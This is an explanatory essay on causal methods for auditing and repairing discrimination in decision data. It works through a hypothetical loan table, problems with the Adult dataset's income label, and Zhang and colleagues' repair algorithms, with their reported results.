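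Software that learns the causal graph from data adds errors of its own. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes a tool whose automatically generated graph of the Adult dataset had an arrow from marital status to gender, which the user had to correct. The same mistake could occur with the loan table. Group, income and approval are all linked to one another, so an arrow from income to group fits the data as well as the reverse. If the software draws the arrow from income to group, income becomes a confounder and the estimated total effect falls from 28 points to 20. A bank that regards income as inadmissible would then leave 8 points uncorrected. Forbidding arrows into protected attributes prevents this error. For the remaining arrows, it is safest to repeat the audit under every graph that neither the data nor informed people can rule out.

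### The income column in Adult

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that use the Adult dataset. Its label supposedly records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An early audit, *FairTest* (2015), found low incomes among 89% of the women and 70% of the men. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) reported indirect discrimination associated with attributes including gender, race and marital status.

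*Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), whose lead author, Babak Salimi, also led the work on Capuchin, casts doubt on such findings. When its software adjusted the comparison between men and women for other columns, the 19-point gap shrank to less than 2. Marital status accounted for most of the difference, because Adult contains more married men than married women and marriage is associated with high income. The paper attributes that association to the income column, which holds adjusted gross income from tax forms and could be a whole household's income when a couple files jointly. It concludes that Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

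Other descriptions of the dataset disagree. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the label as individual income, as do Ding and colleagues, who reconstructed Adult from its source, the 1994 US Current Population Survey. But the original documentation supports Salimi's account, at least on which column the label came from. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *Adult* (1996) says that the extraction kept only records with "AGI" above 100. The repository's page for a sister dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)*, says that dataset's label comes from "total person income", whereas Adult's came from "adjusted gross income".

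IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, a page from a service that distributes the survey's data, states that adjusted gross income in the files for 1992 to 2010 comes from the head of the tax filing unit. IPUMS CPS adds that the survey did not ask respondents directly for its tax variables. The label is therefore almost certainly adjusted gross income, and for many married people it is probably a couple's joint income. It is less clear what the survey recorded for the other spouse. If it entered the joint figure only for the head, the filter on "AGI" would have dropped the spouse, which would help explain the shortage of married women.

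If two spouses earn $30,000 each and file jointly, the head of the couple appears in Adult with $60,000 and counts as a high earner. A single woman on the same $30,000 salary counts as a low earner. An audit that classes marital status as inadmissible would count this difference as discrimination, even though no employer treated her worse. A repair might then relabel single people on $30,000 as high earners to match couples with combined salaries.

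This also affects how to read results on Adult. Salimi and colleagues report that one version of Capuchin removed almost 50% of the discrimination in Adult and reduced accuracy by only 1%. The algorithm can therefore meet a statistical target with little loss of accuracy, but some of what it removed may be an effect of tax filing rather than discrimination. The two analyses by Berarducci and colleagues, which disagreed about whether the gap was a direct effect, have the same problem, since the relationship column partly determines whose income the label contains. Experiments in which researchers plant a known bias in Adult, as Ceccon and colleagues did, are less affected because the researchers know exactly which labels they changed.

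Even if the income column were correct, the choice of threshold would still affect the results. Ding and colleagues found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 but the 89th percentile among women. When they lowered the threshold towards $25,000, making a model select men and women at equal rates reduced its accuracy considerably more. They offer replacement datasets built from a larger census survey, with each person's own total income as the label and an adjustable threshold. For questions about pay and sex, switching to such data makes more sense than repairing Adult.

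### How few records carry the finding

Another test is to see how much data one has to delete before the finding disappears. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents SubCure, a method that searches for the smallest set of records whose removal moves an estimated effect into a chosen range. For a sample of records, it estimates how much the effect would change without each one, deletes the most influential, and repeats, updating the estimates as it goes. A second mode searches for a whole subgroup to remove, such as first-born twins in a certain weight band. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general, so SubCure approximates it.

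| Dataset | Effect studied | Original estimate | Records removed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Owning a house on credit risk | 0.13 | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 0.006 |
| Twins | Being the heavier twin on first-year mortality | −0.016 | 270 of 23,968 (1.1%) | −0.0009 |
| Stack Overflow | Higher education on salary | $13,236 | 67 of 47,702 (0.14%) | $8,269 |
| American Community Survey | Having no disability on wages | $8,774 | 8,400 of 1,188,308 (0.7%) | $11,512 |

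An older method found a smaller set for Twins, 180 records, so SubCure's counts are upper limits on the true minimum. Standard outlier detection did not find the influential records, which suggests that routine data cleaning would miss them. An effect is also not a sound basis for a repair if its sign depends on the estimator, as it does for Twins. Two of the four estimation methods that Gabbay and colleagues tried gave a negative effect, and the other two gave a positive one, 0.011.

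SubCure takes the list of confounders as given, so a finding can pass this test and still be due to a hidden cause. A finding can also fail the test but be robust to hidden bias. SubCure erased an effect in the German Credit data by removing 4.2% of the records, but by an established measure of sensitivity to hidden bias, an analyst would have to replace more than half of the data to cancel that effect. The percentages differ so much partly because SubCure picks the records that matter most, and few real errors would be that selective.

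Closing the gap at both income levels in the loan table requires deleting at least 100 records (10%): 50 refused high earners in group 2 and 50 approved low earners in group 1. This makes the finding more robust than the one in German Credit, a dataset of the same size. Deleting these records would also let the bank pass its next audit by discarding the files of 50 people it may have wronged. It is more useful to pull the original applications for these records and check them for duplicates and entry errors.

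### Repair, investigate or collect better data

The auditor should check the label and the population first, because no later calculation can make up for a column that measures the wrong thing. If the label does not record the decision at issue, or if the file lacks many of the relevant people and nobody can trace them, the auditor should collect better data. The Adult dataset fails this check as evidence about pay discrimination.

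If the data pass, the auditor should set the smallest effect worth correcting, such as the 5 points in the British legislation, before running any tests. She then recomputes the effect under every defensible graph, allowing for every hidden cause, recording error, and gap in the files that an informed person can name. If the effect stays above the threshold throughout, the bank should repair the data. If it shrinks but stays above the threshold, the bank can correct the part that remains, which would be 12 points with a hidden trait as strong as income.

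When a plausible explanation would push the effect below the threshold, the next step depends on whether anyone can check it. The bank should investigate the gap in the loan table, because credit history is an obvious thing for a lender to consider and the bank can probably get it from the original files or a credit bureau. It should then compare approval rates between applicants with the same income and the same length of history. If the 20-point gap remains, the case for repair is much stronger, but if it disappears, the bank still has to decide whether credit history is admissible. If the old histories are lost, the bank should record them for new applicants and repeat the audit on those applicants.

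The bank should not train models on the disputed labels until it has an answer. It should also hide applicants' group membership from its loan officers, which is worth doing whatever the investigation finds.

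## Deciding what the corrected records should say

Suppose the bank finds the old credit histories, and the 20-point gap between the groups remains even among applicants with the same income and length of history. The bank now has good grounds for a correction, but it has to choose one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations below go back to using income as the only other column.

### Three repairs of the same table

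The loan table contains four approval rates, one for each combination of group and income. Removing the discrimination means making the two groups' rates equal at each income level. That leaves two rates to choose, one for high earners and one for low earners, and any values at all will bring the direct effect to zero. A bank that refused everyone would pass. Three choices have some claim to be fair:

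| Repair | High earners approved | Low earners approved | Refusals turned into approvals | Approvals turned into refusals | Total approvals | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling up | 80% | 40% | 100 | 0 | 600 | 8 points |
| Levelling down | 60% | 20% | 0 | 100 | 400 | 8 points |
| Pooling | 72% | 28% | 48 | 48 | 500 | 8.8 points |

Levelling up gives group 2 the rates of group 1. It assumes the bank judged group 1 correctly and that a fair loan officer would have treated everyone that way. It also assumes the bank had the money for 600 loans, although it made only 500.

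Levelling down gives group 1 the rates of group 2, on the assumption that the stricter standard was right and 100 people in group 1 got loans as a favour. It leaves every record in group 2 unchanged, including those of the people the audit identified as victims.

Pooling gives everyone the bank's overall approval rate for their income level, which is 360 of 500 for high earners and 140 of 500 for low earners. At each level, 24 people in group 2 gain an approval and 24 in group 1 lose one. Pooling makes sense if the bank approved the right number of people at each income level but chose too many of them from group 1, as a lender with a fixed budget might.

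A model that reproduced the repaired rates would approve 600, 400 or 500 of the next 1,000 similar applicants, depending on the repair chosen.

One could try to avoid the question by changing as few records as possible. Salimi and colleagues define a minimal repair in a similar way, although Capuchin adds and deletes whole records, whereas the loan example changes labels. In the loan table, the smallest correction changes 80 labels. It raises the approval rate for group 2's high earners to 80% and lowers the rate for group 1's low earners to 20%, because each is the smaller group at its income level. Total approvals stay at 500, but high earners are now 60 percentage points more likely to get a loan than low earners, and the gap between the groups that comes from income grows from 8 points to 12. A fair bank is unlikely to have lent at these rates, since they depend on the sizes of the four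 cells rather than on any view of good lending. There may also be more than one minimal repair. In a four-record example from Salimi and colleagues, adding one record restores the required independence, and so does deleting a different one.

Evidence from outside the table can help. A written lending policy might show which standard the bank meant to apply, and its accounts would show whether it could have funded 100 more loans.

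### Rates without names

Once the bank has chosen its approval rates, it has to decide which applicants' records to change. It refused 80 high earners in group 2, and levelling up means approving 40 of them. There are about 10²³ ways to choose those 40, and all of them give the same audit result.

The table does not even show how many of the 80 refused applicants the bank wronged. If belonging to group 2 never helped anyone, the answer is 40. But the 20-point difference is a net figure, so all 80 might have got loans as members of group 1, while 40 of the 120 approved applicants would have been refused. In both cases, the approval rate would have been 80% if everyone had been in group 1. With the low earners included, the bank wronged between 100 and 200 people.

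Salimi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each applicant to a university has a hidden trait, as random as a coin toss. The university admits the men with one value of the trait and the women with the other. Half of each sex gets in, so sex has no effect on admission rates, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. Data on groups cannot reveal this dependence on sex, and a repair that equalises admission rates would leave it in place.

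Which 40 people the bank relabels makes no difference to a model that uses only income, but it matters for a model that uses more columns. Suppose the bank ranks the 80 by the score of a model trained on the original records without the group column. Since their incomes are the same, the ranking depends on district, and that model has learned to favour the north. The eight who live there all get approvals, along with 32 of the 72 southerners. The approval rate among group 2's high earners is then 100% in the north and 78% in the south, even though the bank never considered district in its original decisions. Choosing at random within each income level avoids this, but it can create a false pattern in a column that the officers did use, as in the credit history example.

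None of this identifies anyone to whom the bank owes an apology or a loan. For that, somebody has to reopen the files.

### Which attributes are admissible, and who decides

Levelling up leaves group 2's approval rate 8 points below group 1's, because fewer of group 2's members have high incomes. If income is admissible, the repair is finished. Capuchin treats an attribute as inadmissible unless the user lists it as admissible. In Salimi and colleagues' admissions example, applicants' hobbies become inadmissible this way, without anyone having to discuss them.

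Now suppose that group 2 earns less because employers discriminated against it. The bank may then decide that income is inadmissible, in which case both groups should have an approval rate of 64%. Group 2 needs 320 approvals, 140 more than it got. There are at least two ways to record this:

- The bank can rewrite incomes, so that 100 of group 2's low earners become high earners, and then apply group 1's rates.
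- It can leave incomes alone and raise group 2's approval rates to 88% for high earners and 48% for low earners.

After the second correction, an auditor who measured the direct effect would report 8 points of discrimination against group 1. A model that read only income could not reproduce the higher rates for group 2 either. It would approve about 68% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, so most of the gap would return. The drawback of rewriting incomes instead is that a lender has good reason to want the true figure, because a woman whose employer underpays her still has to make her repayments from her actual salary.

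Discrimination may also explain only part of the income difference. If it explains half, then half of group 2 would have had high incomes in a fair labour market, and levelling up would give the group 300 approvals and leave a gap of 4 points. Classifying attributes as simply admissible or inadmissible cannot produce this answer, which requires an estimate of how much employers' discrimination lowered pay.

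This problem is common because many accepted criteria reflect past inequality, like the publication count in the tenure case that Alvarez and Ruggieri discuss. They also cite a distinction that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues draw between bias-preserving methods, which treat existing social conditions as neutral, and bias-transforming methods, which do not. Treating income as admissible is bias-preserving. Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law aims to change existing conditions, whereas US law seems not to, so treating income as admissible could be easier to defend in the US than in the EU.

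The bank has an interest in which attributes count as admissible, because each one it adds can only reduce the discrimination it has to correct. The engineer who runs the repair probably knows little about why group 2 earns less. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) lists ten kinds of assumption that designers should state openly before they reason about what would have happened to a person of another race or sex. One is whom they consulted about what race is, and why they chose those people. The same practice would suit decisions about admissibility. The law settles some cases. For the rest, the bank should consult people from the affected group and people who understand lending, and write down its classification and reasons before it sees how many refusals each version would correct. If serious disagreement remains, it can carry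 out the repair both ways and publish both results, which here are 100 and 140 corrected refusals.

### Decisions and outcomes

The labels "approved" and "refused" record officers' decisions, so it makes sense to ask what a fair officer would have decided. But a repayment label records an event, so changing "defaulted" to "repaid" would make a borrower's record false, however badly the bank treated her.

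An outcome label can still need correction. A clerk may have entered it wrongly, or the bank may have helped to cause the outcome. If the bank charged group 2 higher interest and some borrowers defaulted as a result, a fair lender would have seen fewer defaults. It would be better to keep the original column and add a new one for estimated repayment at the standard rate, so that nobody mistakes the estimates for recorded outcomes.

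The larger difficulty is that half of the applicants have no repayment outcome, because the bank refused them. Suppose that 272 of group 1's 320 borrowers repaid (85%), and 162 of group 2's 180 (90%). Nobody knows whether the 500 refused applicants would have repaid. If none of them would have, the repayment rate among all applicants would be 54% in group 1 and 32% in group 2. If all of them would have, the rates would be 90% and 96%. The records therefore do not show which group is more likely to repay, and an auditor who compared only the borrowers would be comparing people the bank had selected by different standards.

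Filling the gaps requires an assumption about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Recording them all as defaults would treat each refusal as proof that the applicant would not have. It is more reasonable to predict each refused applicant's repayment from borrowers with the same income, but this works only if the officers had no other useful information. In the version of the loan table where the officers looked at credit history, 75% of group 2's approved high earners had a long history, compared with 12.5% of those refused. If people with long histories repay more often, the predictions for refused applicants will be too optimistic.

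Changing a decision label does not create a repayment record. After levelling up, the table has 100 new approvals without one, because the bank never made those loans.

### Is the fair world well defined?

All of these corrections rely on the idea of a world in which the bank ignored group membership and the rest of society stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that when the group is a sex or a race, this idea rests on a mistake about what sexes and races are.

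Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism and an intervention can change one without changing the others. An auditor relies on this assumption when she switches an applicant's sex but holds the choice of department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men, so sex as a social category is more than a bodily trait that causes such choices. On their view, these patterns help constitute the category, as atoms constitute a water molecule, and a constituent cannot change while the whole stays the same.

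They use religion as an example. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the pope's infallibility are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it. A modular graph implies that if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it does now and have all its other effects.

The argument is also moral. An admissions officer who turned away people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps cruelly, but we would not object as we do to sex discrimination, because sex affects people's standing in many other parts of life. An auditor who strips away those effects to isolate the effect of "sex on its own" has, on this view, removed what made the conduct discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for separating direct from indirect effects. If they are right, the division of the 28-point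 gap into 20 points of discrimination and 8 points due to income has no special authority.

This objection differs from the familiar one that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, says explicitly that the problem is not the practical limits on manipulation.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by asking what theory of race would make the switch possible. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to switch. Constructivists regard race as a product of history and power, so one cannot detach it from a person and replace it. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They also point out that whether a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan"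 is true depends on which imagined worlds count as similar enough to ours, and that different choices can give contradictory answers.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judges disagreed about what had to stay the same when only his sex was changed. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

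Weinberger (2023) offers one defense of causal methods in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. He discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically white or Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger argues that the researchers could observe how employers responded to a signal of race, the name, without having to change anyone's race. This is compatible with regarding race as a social construct, provided the construct is more than its signals.

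Mossé and colleagues doubt that this goes far enough. To avoid the problem altogether, Weinberger would have to treat schooling, neighbourhood and social position as mere signals too, which leaves a thin notion of race that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé and colleagues instead describe the situation at two levels, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson disc, and we can correctly say that it pecks because the disc is red. This explanation holds even though changing the disc from red to blue must also change its shade, because red is a summary of shades. In their model, race similarly summarises lower-level facts such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling, and changing race means changing some of those facts.

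The model works well if every way of changing race has about the same effect on the outcome, which is often doubtful. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, and then someone has to decide how to combine the two effects. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, the critics ask anyone who runs a test of discrimination to defend a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is fair in light of it. They say they do not consider such tests impossible or misguided. Mossé and colleagues also want these assumptions stated openly, and think a causal model is a good place to write them down. The underlying tension is still under discussion.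 In an April talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) set the idea that social differences define race against the idea that a cause makes a difference when everything else is equal.

How strongly the objection applies to the bank depends on the repair. If officers learned an applicant's group from an entry on the form, the bank can ask what they would have decided had the entry been different, which is a reasonably clear question about a signal. Levelling up can also do without an imagined change of race, since the bank can defend it as a rule for real people: applicants with the same income should have the same chance of a loan. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could still ask why income is the right thing to hold equal, which returns the bank to the question of admissibility. Rewriting group 2's incomes to what they would have been is much more vulnerable to the objection. It requires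 a detailed account of people's lives in a society where group had a different meaning, and imagining a different entry on a form can't replace that account.

### Working against the process or with it

*On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) offers a more modest defence, treating an estimated effect as the start of an inquiry. It proposes that such estimates can lead researchers to the various mechanisms behind a disparity, which policy can then change. This defence relies more on the real world than on the imagined fair one.

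Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways of using a causal analysis. Analysts can work against the data-generating process by identifying the unwanted paths or effects and requiring that they disappear from the result, as all three repairs of the loan table do. They can also work with the process, which means accepting that they control only part of it, studying how decisions alter later data, and looking for decisions that lead to fairer data.

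Tang and colleagues doubt how far anyone can control a social process, and they warn of side effects. They cite a simulation of college admissions by Nilforoshan and colleagues in which several causal definitions of fairness conflicted with the welfare that the decisions later produced. They also suggest that when the same group faces higher hurdles in both lending and school admissions, this is a sign that the problem is too large for one institution. Public investment that helps the group's members everywhere may then do more good than separate adjustments by each lender and school.

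The bank can reasonably correct the labels to counter its officers' preference for group 1. Recording underpaid people as high earners, however, would not raise their pay, while a loan for training or for starting a business might. Such lending is slower and less certain than correcting records, and it gives the bank no corrected table to train on this year, so it does not justify leaving the 20 points in place.

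### Alternatives to repair

The bank can also collect new labels. Reviewers who cannot see applicants' group or district could decide a random sample of the old applications again, which would help with both gaps that the audit left. Approving about 80% of high earners would support levelling up, and approving 60% would support levelling down. A sample of 200 high earners would be enough to distinguish the two rates. Reviewing every refused file in group 2 would also identify the applicants whom the reviewers would have approved. However, the reviewers might share the old officers' habits or guess an applicant's group from the rest of the file. For repayment labels, the bank can lend to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and record whether they repay. Some of those loans will fail, and the bank should treat the losses as the cost of the information.

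The bank could instead leave the records alone and constrain the model, training on the original labels but requiring equal approval rates across groups at each income. In the loan table, the model that best fits the old decisions under this constraint approves 72% of high earners and 28% of low earners. These are the pooled rates, so the bank has chosen one of the three repairs without discussing it. Deleting the group column has the same result when income is the only other input. Salimi and colleagues also note that developers have to build a constraint into each new learning algorithm separately, and that dropping even one inadmissible attribute can noticeably reduce accuracy.

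Of these measures, only changing the decision process directly protects future applicants from biased officers. This could mean hiding applicants' group membership from officers or giving officers written criteria. It does not reduce the bias in the old table, but it may make that table unnecessary if enough new decisions accumulate to train on.

Finally, the bank can choose not to use the data. That is the right choice when nobody can defend a target for the corrected labels, or when the label measures the wrong thing. Amazon in effect did this when it gave up its hiring tool. But without a model, applications go back to the loan officers whose decisions produced the gap.

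## Repair by changing the decision rule in a causal model

A bank that cannot agree on target approval rates can instead look for the smallest change that reduces discrimination to a tolerable level. Zhang and colleagues' *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* describes an early method of this kind, which audits the data, repairs it, and audits it again. The method assumes that the only part of the causal model that needs repair is the table giving the probability of each decision. It replaces that table and generates new records from the altered model.

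### From the graph to the new records

The user supplies the records, a protected attribute, a decision, a list of inadmissible attributes and a threshold τ. The method learns the causal graph with the standard PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of columns and deletes a link when the two columns are statistically independent given some of the others. It then directs the remaining links as far as the data allow. The analyst helps by sorting the columns into tiers, where no column can influence one in an earlier tier. In the finished graph, each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For approval in the loan graph, this table holds the four approval rates.

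Next, the method measures two effects. One is the direct effect. The other, which Zhang and colleagues call indirect discrimination, is the path-specific effect along all paths that pass through an inadmissible attribute. If either exceeds τ, the method looks for a new decision table P′(y | c), where c is a combination of values of the decision's direct causes. With DE(2→1) for the direct effect of changing applicants from group 2 to group 1, and PSE(2→1) for the effect of the same change along the inadmissible paths, the problem is:

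minimise Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]²

subject to:

- DE(2→1) ≤ τ and DE(1→2) ≤ τ
- PSE(2→1) ≤ τ and PSE(1→2) ≤ τ
- P′(Y = 1 | c) + P′(Y = 0 | c) = 1 and P′(y | c) ≥ 0, for every c

The sum runs over every possible complete record v, such as "group 2, high income, refused", and compares its share of the data before and after the repair. The solver looks for the distribution closest to the original in which neither kind of discrimination exceeds the threshold. The constraints with the arrow reversed prevent the repair from discriminating against group 1 instead, and the last line ensures that the new entries are probabilities. Because the effects are weighted sums of those entries and the objective is a sum of squares, this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

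Finally, the method draws a new dataset from the model with the new decision table. Everything that comes before the decision, such as income, keeps its old distribution.

Suppose the bank runs this programme on the loan table with income admissible and a threshold of 5 points. The programme sets group 1's approval rates at 76% for high earners and 28% for low earners, and group 2's at 68% and 25%. These rates are not close to those produced by levelling up, levelling down or pooling. Like the rates that change the fewest labels, they depend on the sizes of the four cells. Squaring penalises changes to large cells more heavily, so the rates in the two cells with 200 applicants move further than those in the two with 300.

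The limit also applies only to the average gap. The gap is still 8.5 points among high earners and just under 3 among low earners, which averages to 5 when weighted by group 2's income distribution and 6 when weighted by group 1's.

If income is inadmissible, the effect through income must also fall from 8 points to 5. The method cannot change anyone's income, so it makes the decision depend less on income. In group 2, the advantage of high earners over low earners would shrink from 40 points to 25.

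### When an effect cannot be computed

The data do not determine the indirect effect when the graph contains a recanting witness. For example, education is a recanting witness if it affects approval both directly and through income, and the bank classes education as admissible but income as inadmissible. In the 2017 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues' audit returns "unknown" for indirect discrimination in such cases.

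The repair can still go ahead. For each witness, the method finds the direct causes of the decision that the witness reaches through an inadmissible attribute, and deletes their arrows into the decision. Here, it would delete the arrow from income to approval, so the new decision rule would ignore income. This guarantees that the disputed path carries no effect, but the method deletes the same arrows whether that effect was half a point or ten. It can also remove an admissible column from the rule. If income affected savings and savings affected approval, the method would delete the arrow from savings to approval too.

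Zhang, Wu and Wu later offered a less drastic option in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. They derived upper and lower bounds on the indirect effect. If the upper bound is below the threshold, the bank can leave the arrows unchanged.

### Results on Adult and the Dutch census

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset and the 2001 Dutch census. They used sex as the protected attribute, marital status as the inadmissible attribute, and a threshold of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. In the Dutch data, the "decision" is whether a person has a high-income occupation.

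| Dataset | Effect | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Direct | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Adult | Indirect, through marital status | 0.175 | 0.049 |
| Dutch census | Direct | 0.220 | 0.050 |
| Dutch census | Indirect, through marital status | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The Adult result says little about pay discrimination, because of the defect in the income column.

In both datasets, the effect that exceeded the limit ended up almost exactly at the limit. This is by design, because reducing it further would change the original data more. A user who considers any discrimination intolerable has to set τ to zero. Each effect has its own limit, so a repaired dataset can keep 5 points of direct and 5 points of indirect discrimination and still pass.

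A small dataset can fail the re-audit by chance if the repair stops at the limit. If the bank drew 1,000 new records from a model with a direct effect of exactly 5 points, the sample would fail about half the time. The bank could avoid this by aiming for a smaller effect or by generating many more records.

### Models trained on the repaired data

Zhang and colleagues then split Adult into training and test data, repaired the training data, trained two kinds of model on it and audited the models' predictions for the test data. They compared their method with three older ones.

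*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the disparate impact remover. Disparate impact is the US legal term for a selection process that looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. The remover keeps the protected attribute and the labels as they are, and changes the other columns until nobody can predict the protected attribute from them. For example, if a woman's working hours are at the 30th percentile for women, the remover replaces them with a value between the 30th percentiles for women and for men.

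Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders proposed local massaging and local preferential sampling in 2011. Both methods divide the records by a column that may explain part of the gap, then remove the rest of the gap within each subset. Massaging changes some people's labels, while sampling changes how many records of each kind the data contain.

The figures below are for a support vector machine. Those for a decision tree were almost identical.

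| | Zhang and colleagues | Disparate impact remover | Local massaging | Local preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: direct effect | 0.013 | 0.001 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Training data: indirect effect | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| Predictions: direct effect | 0.023 | 0.005 | −0.124 | −0.051 |
| Predictions: indirect effect | 0.041 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.5% | 76.8% | 76.6% |

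The remover's training data passed the audit, but the predictions of a model trained on it still had an indirect effect of 0.167, nearly as large as in the original data. The model had learned its rule from altered columns, but the test data contained people's real values, which still carry information about sex. The method of Zhang and colleagues changes only how the decision depends on its causes, so new applicants resemble those in the training data and the repaired rule applies to them.

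This comparison is somewhat unfair to the remover. Zhang and colleagues describe repairing only the training data, but the software version that Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) tested in *Through the Data Management Lens* also alters the test data. Altering the test data too would probably have lowered the 0.167. However, a bank would then have to adjust each new applicant's figures according to her group before scoring her, which could be hard to defend in court.

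The remover's models were about one percentage point more accurate. The test labels were probably the original ones, so part of that advantage may come from reproducing the discrimination that the audit found. The remover also distorted the training data more than four times as much, by the paper's measure.

Massaging and sampling did worse on both counts. Their direct effects were negative, meaning that the data favoured women over men with the same recorded attributes, and their indirect effects stayed well above the limit. These methods use differences in rates without separating the paths behind them, so they probably offset indirect discrimination against women with direct discrimination against men. The bank would do something similar if it raised group 2's approval rates to make up for lower incomes.

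Zhang and colleagues at first claimed that their repair ensures that models trained on the data will not discriminate. A few months later, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) proved in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that removing discrimination from training data does not guarantee this, because a model's errors can bring discrimination back. They also retested the repair on artificial data modelled on Adult, where the total effect of sex was 0.13. Even after they corrected for the model's errors, an effect of 0.09 to 0.11 remained in the predictions.

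### A limit for every subgroup

*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* covers only direct discrimination but applies a stricter test. The gap between the groups must be below τ for every combination of values of the decision's other direct causes, so a small gap among low earners can no longer offset a large one among high earners. Zhang and colleagues prove that this test is sufficient, because the gap in any other valid comparison is a weighted average of these gaps and so must also be below τ.

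They offer two repairs. MGraph solves a quadratic programme like the one above, with a limit for each combination, and generates new records. MData keeps the real records. Wherever the protected group trails by more than τ, it picks refused members of that group at random and approves enough of them to bring the gap down to τ. With a 5-point threshold, the methods give the following approval rates for the loan table:

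| | Group 1, high income | Group 2, high income | Group 1, low income | Group 2, low income | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 500 |
| Limit on the average effect | 76.4% | 68.0% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 497 |
| MGraph | 75.4% | 70.4% | 29.6% | 24.6% | 500 |
| MData | 80% | 75% | 40% | 35% | 575 |

MData amounts to levelling up that stops 5 points short, and it is the easiest of the three to explain to an applicant. But it always changes the protected group's labels, which has the unpleasant effect of turning some of that group's approvals into refusals wherever the group is ahead by more than τ.

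This matters in Adult, where the direct causes of income define 376 non-empty subgroups. Women trailed by more than 5 points in 90 of them and led by more than 5 points in 49, and the average gap was close to zero. Many of these differences may be due to chance, since the gaps ranged from 85 points in women's favour to 67 in men's and some subgroups are probably tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest a relaxed test, which requires only that a chosen share of the gaps be below τ. They estimate the share with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a guaranteed minimum from the mean and variance alone. This minimum is very conservative. In Adult, 63% of the subgroups had gaps within 5 points, but the formula gives a negative number for that threshold, which guarantees nothing.

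The Dutch result is much clearer. Education and age define 12 subgroups, and women trailed in all of them, by 6 to 44 points.

With the threshold at 0.05, MGraph changed 676 of the 65,123 records the paper counts in Adult, and MData changed 790. In the Dutch census, each changed about 8,800 of 60,421. Local massaging, applied to one column after another, changed 31,506 records in Adult and still left 97 subgroups over the limit. Local preferential sampling changed 14,962 and left 108. Correcting one column can disturb the balance within another, which is one reason repeating these methods column by column still leaves subgroups over the limit.

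Tightening the threshold requires more changes, but not prohibitively many. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 0.10 to 0.025, the number of records that MGraph changed rose from 326 to 1,046 in Adult and from 6,595 to 10,315 in the Dutch census.

### Costs of the method

To make the computation feasible, Zhang and colleagues reduced every column in Adult, and age in the Dutch census, to two values. This can distort the audit. Suppose the high earners in group 1 earn more on average than those in group 2, and the bank lends more readily to richer people. A two-valued income column would hide that difference, so the part of the 20-point gap it causes would appear in the audit as direct discrimination. The repaired data have the same two-valued columns, so few lenders would want to train a model on them.

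The better reason for reducing columns to two values is sparse data, because columns with more values leave many combinations with few records or none. Computing time alone hardly justifies the loss of detail. The PC algorithm took 52 seconds on the two-valued Adult data and 75 minutes on the original, but 75 minutes is acceptable for a repair that a bank makes once.

The repair also depends on the graph. The method assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones, and if the algorithm leaves out the arrow from group to approval, the direct effect is zero by assumption. The graph also depends on how the analyst sorts the variables into tiers, and Zhang and colleagues put marital status in the second tier in one paper and in the third, alongside income, in the other. The re-audit is unlikely to expose such mistakes, because the new records come from the same graph and share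 its errors.

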